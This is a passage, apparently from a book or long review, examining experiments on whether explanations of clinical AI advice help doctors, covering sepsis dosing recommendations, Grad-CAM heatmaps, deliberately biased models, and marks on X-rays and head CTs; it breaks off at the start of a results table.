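Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure until the organs get too little blood. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluid, vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow blood vessels), or both. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much fluid can build up in the lungs and worsen kidney injury.

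The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) suggest giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2 liters for a 70-kilogram adult. The campaign rates the certainty of the evidence as low. If circulation is still poor afterward, it accepts giving further fluid either generously or sparingly.

Trials haven't settled whether it is better to restrict fluid in sepsis or give it freely. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) describes a US trial of 1,563 patients in which 14.0% died within 90 days when doctors restricted fluid and 14.9% when they gave it freely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages could be this close even if more fluid helps some patients and harms others. According to Araghi, more fluid fails to raise the heart's output in about half of unstable intensive care patients at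 any given moment.

An experiment on these doses can therefore show whether doctors like an explanation and whether it changes what they prescribe, but not whether it makes their prescriptions correct more often.

### What an explanation added to a recommended dose

The sepsis alerts at Duke and Hopkins flagged patients for staff to examine. The AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, recommends treatment for patients with sepsis. Its developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups by patient condition. For each group, the system estimates which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives the best chance of survival.

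In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. Three of the five researchers had helped create the AI Clinician. After four practice cases, each doctor chose doses for 12 patients from written records. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses that earlier doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

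| What doctors saw | Average difference in fluid dose from no advice | Average difference in vasopressor dose | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL per hour | 0.04 µg/kg per minute | 83 seconds |
| AI's doses | 90 mL per hour | 0.05 µg/kg per minute | 79 seconds |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 mL per hour | 0.05 µg/kg per minute | 83 seconds |

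The AI's advice significantly changed the doses of both drugs, but adding an explanation made almost no difference. The experiment counted differences in either direction as positive, so ordinary disagreement among doctors would produce some difference even if they ignored the advice. That may account for much of the 70 mL difference in the second row, which was not statistically significant. The AI also recommended different doses than earlier doctors had given, so the experiment can't show whether doctors trust an AI more than they trust their peers.

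The explanation may have added so little because it listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their group. A potassium level could top the list because it was typical of the group, even if it had nothing to do with the recommended dose. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommended dose alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

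Afterward, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. The ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor's doses matched the AI's explained advice, so the researchers doubted that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations. That doubt is reasonable if the aim is to measure influence. But the mismatch doesn't show that doctors were wrong about what had helped them, because a doctor who used an explanation to spot a poor recommendation could call it useful and still prescribe a very different dose.

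Doctors' doses became more alike when the AI recommended less than they would normally give, but more varied when it recommended more. A hospital that used such a tool to standardize care could therefore increase variation among patients for whom the AI recommended higher doses than usual.

### Deliberately unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The same team then moved the task to a simulated intensive care room, with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Two papers describe this experiment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked.

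Each doctor examined six patients and prescribed doses for the next hour. The doctor then saw the AI's recommendation on a large screen, could change the prescription, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous. One of these was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

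Four explanations appeared around the recommendation at the same time:

- a sentence about how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five patient factors that had contributed most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes cases where doctors would have allowed the doses but asked for a senior opinion. In about 6 of 76 cases, the doctor neither stopped the unsafe doses nor asked for help. Stopping a safe recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because "safe" meant only that the doses weren't extreme, and a doctor could reasonably prefer others.

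The eye-tracking glasses counted fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot.

| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each explanation | 75 | 94 |

Fixations on the screen averaged more than 135 milliseconds, so the doctors spent at least 10 seconds on each explanation, or 40 seconds on all four. They had no time limit. A physician with other patients waiting might not spend 40 seconds reading about a dose she has already decided to reject.

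The doctors looked significantly more at the screen when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation. They fixated on the explanations about a quarter more often than when the advice was safe, but the study was too small to tell whether that increase was real. Doctors who looked at the screen more did not move their doses noticeably more or less toward the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that there was no clear sign that explanations helped doctors avoid unsafe advice.

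The explanations in this experiment had little chance of helping doctors tell safe doses from unsafe ones. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the doses were safe or unsafe, and the unsafe doses were extreme enough for most doctors to recognize without help. An explanation might be more useful when a dose is only somewhat too high, or when the AI has misread one laboratory result, but the experiment tested neither case.

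The doctors also didn't look at the chart or monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may have rejected the advice without checking it, or they may have compared it from memory with the doses they had just chosen after examining the patient. Deciding first may have protected them from the unsafe advice, as in the alien experiments. A doctor who saw the AI's doses on arrival might have needed the chart much more.

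Spoken reasons did occasionally change a doctor's mind. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to defend the AI, and two of the 38 doctors, both junior, withdrew their objection. Junior doctors were also much more likely than seniors to ask for a second opinion. On a real ward, those second opinions would probably have caught some of their mistakes.

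### Accepting part of a recommendation

A dose recommendation has several parts, and a doctor can accept one and reject another. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 US intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. The team used a retrained version of the AI Clinician and chose cases in which its advice differed from what clinicians usually did.

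The first patient always came without AI advice. The second came with a text recommendation, and the third with a text recommendation and a SHAP chart. The fourth came with a text recommendation and a chart of five alternative treatments, which showed the AI's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
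| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed all of it when unsure, and none of it when confident |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Clinicians who negotiated were more willing to defer to the AI when the patient seemed stable. One would have tried fluid first but accepted the vasopressor the AI recommended because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". Another already agreed with the general plan and was glad to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid because that left "one less decision" to make. A third didn't object to the vasopressor but would have started with fluid and added the drug a couple of hours later if the patient hadn't responded.

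The chart of alternatives sometimes made the AI's recommendation more persuasive. One clinician had planned to restart vasopressors but switched to fluid after seeing that very few others had restarted them in similar patients. The chart shows what clinicians commonly do, which may not be what is best, and three participants worried that it would teach beginners other people's mistakes.

The SHAP chart was less helpful for choosing between treatments. One clinician asked why a low reading on a kidney test should lead to fluid and not vasopressors, couldn't find a reason, and rejected the advice. The chart couldn't have answered that question, because it showed only why the model had put the patient in a particular group, not why it recommended one treatment over another for that group.

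Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, although they always saw the chart later, when they knew the tool better. But they matched the AI on both treatments about 42% of the time regardless of how the researchers presented its advice, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen it.

The explanations may also have made the work harder. Clinicians rated cases as about one point more difficult with the chart of alternatives than without AI, though the fixed order could partly explain this too. One clinician expected the recommendation to depend on the pressure in a large vein, found a kidney test in the chart instead, and said they had to "spend a little bit more mental energy thinking about that". Any extra effort did little to help the seven who ignored the advice.

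Recording only whether a clinician agreed with the AI would miss most of this behavior. The behavior also makes the AI's benefits harder to predict. If a doctor gives the recommended fluid now but delays the vasopressor, the patient gets a plan that neither the doctor nor the AI originally proposed, and the AI's survival estimate no longer applies.

### Looking at the reasons instead of the roster

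Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted to check something at the bedside that the AI had no data on. Several mentioned raising the patient's legs, which briefly sends more blood to the heart and shows whether extra fluid is likely to help. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests using such tests rather than physical examination alone. An explanation of the AI's recommended dose can't replace such a test, but it might make a hurried clinician feel less need to do one.

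*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026) provides a hint of this: hospital staff valued explanations but were no more likely to follow the advice when they received them. The 16 participants, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, judged two sets of six suggested roster changes, one with short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing" and one without.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
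|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share spent on the roster (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |

The researchers conclude that the reasons "substituted for" independent checking and served mainly as reassurance. They compare this to earlier findings that people trust advice more when it comes with a justification, regardless of its content.

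That is possible, but the figures are also consistent with efficient checking. A planner who reads that a shift is overstaffed knows what to look for and may need less time to confirm it. The researchers didn't score whether accepting each suggestion was right, so their results can't show whether the checking was efficient or careless. Three participants also missed the reasons entirely. Planting a few bad suggestions with plausible reasons could have shown whether planners who looked less at the roster accepted more of them.

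Even a planner who reads the reason carefully would need to check some things herself. A shift may be overstaffed, but she can't tell from "reduction of overstaffing" whether the nurse had asked to work it. Participants wanted a person to review the roster because of gaps like this.

### How much eye movements reveal

Eye tracking, which researchers have also used with dermatologists, can show that a clinician never looked at an explanation and so can't have used it. It is much weaker evidence of what clinicians thought about the explanations they did see.

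In the simulated ward, doctors' usefulness ratings did not match how much they had looked at any of the four explanations. Relative to their size on the screen, the past cases drew the most looks, but doctors rated them the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The past cases contained a lot of text, so doctors may have looked at them longer just because they took longer to read. The doctors might also have been confused, or searching for something relevant. A quick look could equally mean that an experienced doctor had understood a simple chart at once.

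Different measures of attention can also conflict. Doctors looked at the AI screen far more than expected from its size, but they blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's advice and explanations as when looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have looked at the AI's output a lot without concentrating hard on it.

The eye-tracking equipment worked for only half of the 38 doctors. About a third of those it tracked were senior, compared with just over half of the whole group. The results may therefore be less informative about experienced doctors, who probably don't need to look at a chart for as long.

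*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, argues that gaze should complement measures of people's decisions. Researchers studying drug doses could combine the two by planting an error that doctors could discover only from one laboratory result. If doctors who looked at that result after reading the explanation rejected the dose more often, and doctors who saw the dose without an explanation rarely looked at the result, that would be good evidence that the explanation had prompted a useful check.

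## Heatmaps on scans, and the test with a biased model

Developers put heatmaps on X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. A heatmap seems easier to check than the reasons for a drug dose. The doctor can see for herself whether the color falls on a patch of diseased lung, and she should suspect a problem if it falls on a collarbone instead. Researchers tested whether clinicians notice such problems by giving them a deliberately biased model.

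### How Grad-CAM colors a scan

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for neural networks that process an image through a series of layers. Suppose a network has estimated the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. To make a heatmap, the software works backward from that score:

1. It takes the output of the last layer that still keeps track of location. This output is a stack of coarse grids, often 7 cells by 7. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
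2. It calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if each value in a grid rose slightly. The average over the grid is that pattern's weight.
3. It multiplies every value by its pattern's weight and adds up the results for each cell.
4. It changes negative totals to zero, which leaves only the regions that favor pneumonia.
5. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colors it, usually with red for the highest totals.

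Say the network has learned only three patterns. Pattern A responds to white patches in the lung and has a weight of 0.5. Pattern B responds to thin, pale bone and has a weight of 1. Pattern C responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.5.

| Region | A | B | C | Total | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lung with a white patch | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Red |
| Middle of the lung, behind a thin rib | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | Red |
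| Clear upper lung | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1.5, changed to 0 | None |

The first two regions are equally red, although the model found a possible sign of infection in one and a sign of old age in the other. A doctor who sees red over the middle of the lung will probably assume that the model found an infection there. In step 3, the software adds the patterns together and loses the information that would correct her. In step 4, it removes the evidence against pneumonia. Real networks have hundreds of patterns, and most of them don't correspond to anything doctors have a name for.

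Heatmaps also show location only roughly. One cell in a 7-by-7 grid covers about 2% of the image, so a small nodule is marked by a large, blurry patch of color. Many displays rescale each heatmap so that its highest value is always red, which can make weak evidence look strong.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized vignette study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The vignettes described patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Clinicians reviewed each patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and chest X-ray. They then judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive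 pulmonary disease (COPD) had contributed, because a patient can have more than one of these.

Each clinician saw nine vignettes. The first two had no AI predictions and served as a baseline, the next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Of the clinicians, 226 were randomly assigned to see heatmaps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

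| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

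The biased models harmed clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard model helped them. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

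There is no sign, though, that the heatmaps made clinicians more gullible. If heatmaps had only persuaded clinicians to agree with the AI, clinicians shown a biased model's predictions should have been less accurate with heatmaps than without them.

This was a fairer test of explanations than the simulated intensive care ward, where each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or not. Here, when a biased model relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted signs such as low bone density instead of disease in the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant these heatmaps to look obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the predictions. The heatmaps gave about as clear a warning as heatmaps can, and regulators had recently recommended explanations as a protection against model errors.

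To use that warning, a clinician has to notice that the color is on bone and realize that the model's score may not be based on the lungs. She then has to disregard that score, which she has already seen. The accuracy figures don't show at which of these steps clinicians went wrong.

### Was the test too harsh?

Clinicians saw these models in an online survey, with little time to learn how to interpret a heatmap, and saw only three predictions from biased ones. On a ward, a clinician who repeatedly saw heatmaps highlight elderly patients' bones might eventually recognize the bias. The researchers acknowledge that the survey differed from clinical work and that the participants were younger than average. They also say that clinicians who don't make treatment decisions, presumably including radiologists, might understand the heatmaps better.

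These are good reasons to repeat the test with trained users. But the test was easier than clinical practice in two ways. The heatmaps highlighted only irrelevant areas, whereas a real biased model will often use genuine signs of disease as well, so its heatmaps would look more reasonable. The clinicians also had no other patients waiting. Better training would have to make up for both differences before heatmaps could protect patients on a busy ward.

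The same researchers later tried hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to assess similar patients. For conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. For a second group of clinicians, the message "the model defers to you" replaced those predictions. This restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians more often failed to give needed treatment than they did without AI.

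They did this even though each had confirmed before starting that a hidden prediction didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A hospital doesn't have the diagnoses in advance, so its software would miss some wrong predictions.

### Brain tumors and the most faithful of 16 heatmaps

A heatmap can also fail because it misrepresents the model. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their study of 35 neurosurgeons, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They compared 16 ways of making heatmaps and chose SmoothGrad, which was the most faithful to their model. SmoothGrad measures how much a slight change at each point in the scan would change the prediction, and averages the results over several copies of the scan with random noise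 added.

The surgeons had to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, from lower-grade gliomas. They judged each scan first on their own, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing the heatmap. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and the heatmap added a statistically insignificant 0.8 percentage points. The AI alone was 88.0% accurate.

| | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
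|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed, out of 759 | 44 | 13 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 36 | 9 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8 | 4 |

After seeing the prediction, surgeons changed their minds only when they had disagreed with the AI, so they became more accurate by agreeing with it more often. The heatmap would have needed to help them spot the AI's errors, but with only 13 changes in 759 decisions, it could have done little of that.

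Interviews suggest why. One surgeon wondered whether a colored area was dead tissue at the center of the tumor, but a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere had no color. "I don't know, it's just confusing," the surgeon said. Another asked why areas outside the tumor were colored. The six neurosurgeons surveyed in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) likewise expected the color to mark the features inside the tumor that determine its grade.

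A heatmap that looked sensible wasn't a reliable sign of a correct prediction, either. Surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgment. They gave the heatmap for one of the wrong predictions an average of 4.1, higher than the 3.1 they gave the heatmap for a correct one.

When asked before each heatmap whether they wanted to check it, 23 of the 35 surgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. The surgeons said yes more often when they disagreed with the AI, much like the people in the student-dropout experiment who skimmed explanations when the AI agreed with them.

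Surgeons always saw the heatmap last, after committing to two answers, which may have made them reluctant to change again. A study that showed some surgeons the prediction and heatmap together might have found a larger effect. SmoothGrad was the most faithful of 16 methods, but it may still not have been very faithful. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, argue that an explanation has to be both technically sound and clinically useful, and SmoothGrad was chosen only for its technical soundness.

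### Where heatmaps did help

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each. Every radiologist saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

The heatmap group had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for the group that saw only the score, a statistically significant difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of X-rays with lesions and the percentage of lesion-free X-rays that radiologists identified correctly. Both groups caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the heatmap group did better only on lesion-free X-rays. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of these with heatmaps and 68% without.

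Heatmaps did not significantly change the time spent per image, which was about 11 seconds in the group without them.

But the radiologists didn't get better at catching the AI's mistakes. With heatmaps, they followed correct predictions 82.1% of the time instead of 72.4%, and overruled wrong ones 50.8% of the time instead of 57.7%. The used-car experiment showed the same pattern. If those rates held for a worse model, heatmaps would lower the radiologists' overall accuracy when the model was right less than about 42% of the time.

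Senoner and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with workers at a Siemens electronics factory, where heatmaps did help people catch errors. The workers overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without. They were looking for defects such as missing components, and could compare the colored spot in each image with the same spot in a picture of a faultless product shown beside it.

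When a patient has respiratory failure, a doctor can't tell pneumonia from heart failure by looking at one spot on a scan, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's history, examination and blood tests. Heatmaps probably help most when knowing where to look is enough to make the diagnosis. Boxes and outlines around abnormalities show the location more precisely than heatmaps do.

### The "false hope" argument

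In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had warned against relying on such explanations. They argue that current methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient.

One problem with heatmaps is that they show which region of an X-ray influenced the model, but not what in that region it used. A red region contains many things the model could have used, some relevant and some not, so the doctor assumes it used whatever she would have looked for herself. If part of the lung is red, she assumes the model found pneumonia there, and she becomes more confident because of reasoning she supplied herself.

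The other reason is that an explanation of a black box is an approximation, and nobody knows how accurate it is for a given patient. When a heatmap highlights an unexpected part of the scan, the model may have made a mistake, or the heatmap may have misrepresented a model that was right. The doctor has no good way to check either the model's output or the heatmap.

Ghassemi and colleagues would keep explanations for developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many patients. They would rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other hospitals, for reassurance about a model's predictions. Doctors already prescribe some drugs on a similar basis, because trials show they work even though nobody fully understands how.

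In the same year, Babic and colleagues also criticized such explanations, saying they provide "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *To explain or not to explain?* reviews the argument that a system's proven performance matters more than whether its outputs can be explained.

The neurosurgeons' trust ratings fit this view. Their average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw how it had performed on test scans. After they used it on 25 scans with heatmaps, the average was 6.6.

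### How well heatmaps match models and disease

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones and made the heatmaps again. A faithful heatmap should then change drastically, but with some methods the heatmaps barely changed, because they mostly traced edges in the image. Grad-CAM passed this test, but passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the model, not that it correctly marks the parts of the image the model used.

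AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes how a team from Stanford and New York University tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, on chest X-rays. The heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. But a heatmap that misses the disease may still be faithful, because the model may have relied on something else. In that case, the heatmap has correctly revealed a problem.

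That comparison dates from 2022 and used image networks that were common at the time. Many newer models are vision transformers, which can produce attention maps showing how much weight they gave to each region of an image. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) describes these maps as another way of showing which regions mattered. They still mark a place without showing what the model found there. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability and limited faithfulness among the weaknesses of explanation methods.

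Concept-based explanations show what the model found in medical terms, such as "fluid around the lung", instead of with color alone. Ud Din and colleagues found that in several studies these explanations were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the AI, while the effect of heatmaps on decisions was less clear.

### Replies, and models that need no separate explanation

Defenders of explanations point out that explanations have exposed serious faults in models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong predictor. The model could easily make errors in a hospital where priests visit at different times. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* cites a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, in which some of a pneumonia model's good results came from misleading correlations.

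Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use, so these examples don't really contradict their argument. A developer can compare hundreds of explanations and has time to investigate a strange one. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to recognize a fault from three cases while also diagnosing the patients.

A better reply is that validation has gaps too. A model that has learned a shortcut may pass every test on data that contain the same shortcut. And even a doctor who knows that a model is right for 90% of patients needs some way to recognize when it is wrong. This seems right, but it doesn't show that heatmaps meet that need. Hospitals should use validation to decide whether to install a model, and anything shown beside each prediction should have to pass a test like Jabbour's.

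Another reply, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made in 2019, is to build models that people can follow directly instead of explaining black boxes. One design first estimates findings that doctors recognize, then combines them into a score using weights the doctor can see. Suppose such a model gives an 85-year-old a high pneumonia score but detects no white patches or fluid in the lungs. The doctor can see at once that no lung finding supports the score. With Grad-CAM, she would have to infer this from the position of a red patch.

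The explanation can't misrepresent how the model combined the findings, because it displays the reasons the model used. However, the part of the model that turns pixels into findings is usually a black box, and it can be wrong about whether there is fluid. Making the model rely on named findings may also reduce its accuracy if they leave out something useful in the image.

Even a fully transparent model would need testing with clinicians, because they could ignore a list of findings just as they failed to act on heatmaps that the researchers thought were obvious.

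### Learning from outcomes

If explanations don't reveal a bad model, clinicians seem unlikely to discover it from their patients' outcomes without help, judging by two experiments by Vinas and colleagues. They recruited 223 physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for the other. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians saw no explanations for them.

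| | Drug works equally well for everyone | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
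| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians changed the evidence they saw by following the labels. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only 7 untreated for comparison. Most of the treated patients recovered, so the drug seemed to work. But about 13 of the roughly 19 "less sensitive" patients whom the same physician left untreated also recovered, so anyone who kept a tally would have had good reason to doubt the drug.

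The physicians' behavior may have been more reasonable than it looks. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification, and on a real ward they would also have a patient's history and their own experience of the disease. Still, the physicians misjudged how well the drug worked even though they had just seen whether each of 60 patients recovered.

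Real outcomes are harder to learn from because they may come days later, after several other treatments, and a doctor on a different shift may see them. A hospital that wants to catch a bad model therefore needs someone to count the outcomes, including those of patients the model advised against treating.

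## Findings marked on X-rays, head CT and ultrasound

A doctor can check an arrow on a head CT in a few seconds. Fresh blood usually looks brighter than the brain around it, so she looks where the arrow points and decides whether the bright spot is blood or something else, such as calcium. With a heatmap, she would first have to guess what the model had detected in the colored region.

The arrow can be useful because the clinician can compare it with the scan, even though it may reveal very little about how the software reached its answer. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an observation study of cancer staging, found that one type of explanation similarly let radiologists verify individual lesions and catch local errors, although it wasn't detailed enough to justify the overall stage.

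Doctors can use marks to recognize false alarms, but not to find a bleed or other abnormality that the software missed, because the software marks only what it detects.

### Arrows and boxes on chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared advice with and without arrows pointing to the abnormality. The study recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and four of the X-rays also had arrows. The researchers told about half of the participants that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

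The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points for non-radiologists and 3.4 points for radiologists, but only the first increase was statistically significant. The paper's title emphasizes the benefit to non-radiologists, but the difference of about 2 points between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Radiologists may also have needed the arrows less because they already knew where to look from the written findings. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

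All the advice Gaube and colleagues gave physicians was correct, and they counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. Arrows that only made physicians more likely to accept advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same result. They chose correct advice to test an ideal case, and they say the effect of marking wrong advice still needs to be studied. They had to leave out the only normal X-ray because it had nothing for an arrow to point to.

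In a later experiment, described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a team led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood gave eight chest X-rays to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. A simulated AI gave correct advice on six of the X-rays and wrong advice on two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspected abnormality, which the researchers called a local explanation. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's.

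| | Box around the abnormality | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Physicians shown boxes were significantly more accurate than those shown comparison X-rays when the AI was right. They were less accurate when it was wrong, but that difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment had few such cases. If both differences are real, boxes would give better overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. Nobody saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the boxes may have improved accuracy, or the comparison X-rays may have reduced it.

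The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is how quickly a physician agrees or disagrees with the AI's advice. Someone who agrees after 10 seconds scores higher than someone who agrees after 20. Boxes increased simple trust whether the AI was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as physicians relying on the AI without verifying its advice.

Speed alone doesn't establish that. A box also makes checking faster, so a physician could agree sooner because she found the abnormality sooner. But the physicians with boxes didn't catch more of the wrong advice, as they should have if they were checking well. For one normal X-ray, the AI sometimes suggested pneumonia. Only 6 of the 28 physicians who saw this advice with a box gave the right answer, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw it with a comparison X-ray. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that doctors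 will reject a wrong mark just because they are able to.

Marks may work less well for pneumonia, because a faint shadow in the lung can look like an infection to someone who has just read that it is one, and the box draws attention to it. Radiologists prepared the marks in both experiments, so they were also better than many hospitals could expect. Software can put a box in the wrong place even when its diagnosis is right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a chest X-ray experiment with 85 doctors and medical students, therefore considered the correctness of the explanation separately from the correctness of the AI's diagnosis.

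### The head CT trial

Unlike either X-ray experiment, a trial on brain bleeding had physicians read some images without any advice. It also tested AI advice with and without marks. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues first reported the trial in a 2024 preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in 2026.

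The 125 participants came from 10 countries. Fifty were radiologists, and the rest were physicians from other specialties or medical trainees. Each read the same 50 head CTs in three sessions, in random order: once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and marks on the scan. For each scan, they decided whether the patient had bleeding inside the skull and rated their confidence. The AI was right about 80% of the scans.

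Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives the published figures. They don't all use the same comparison.

| Outcome | Marked advice compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
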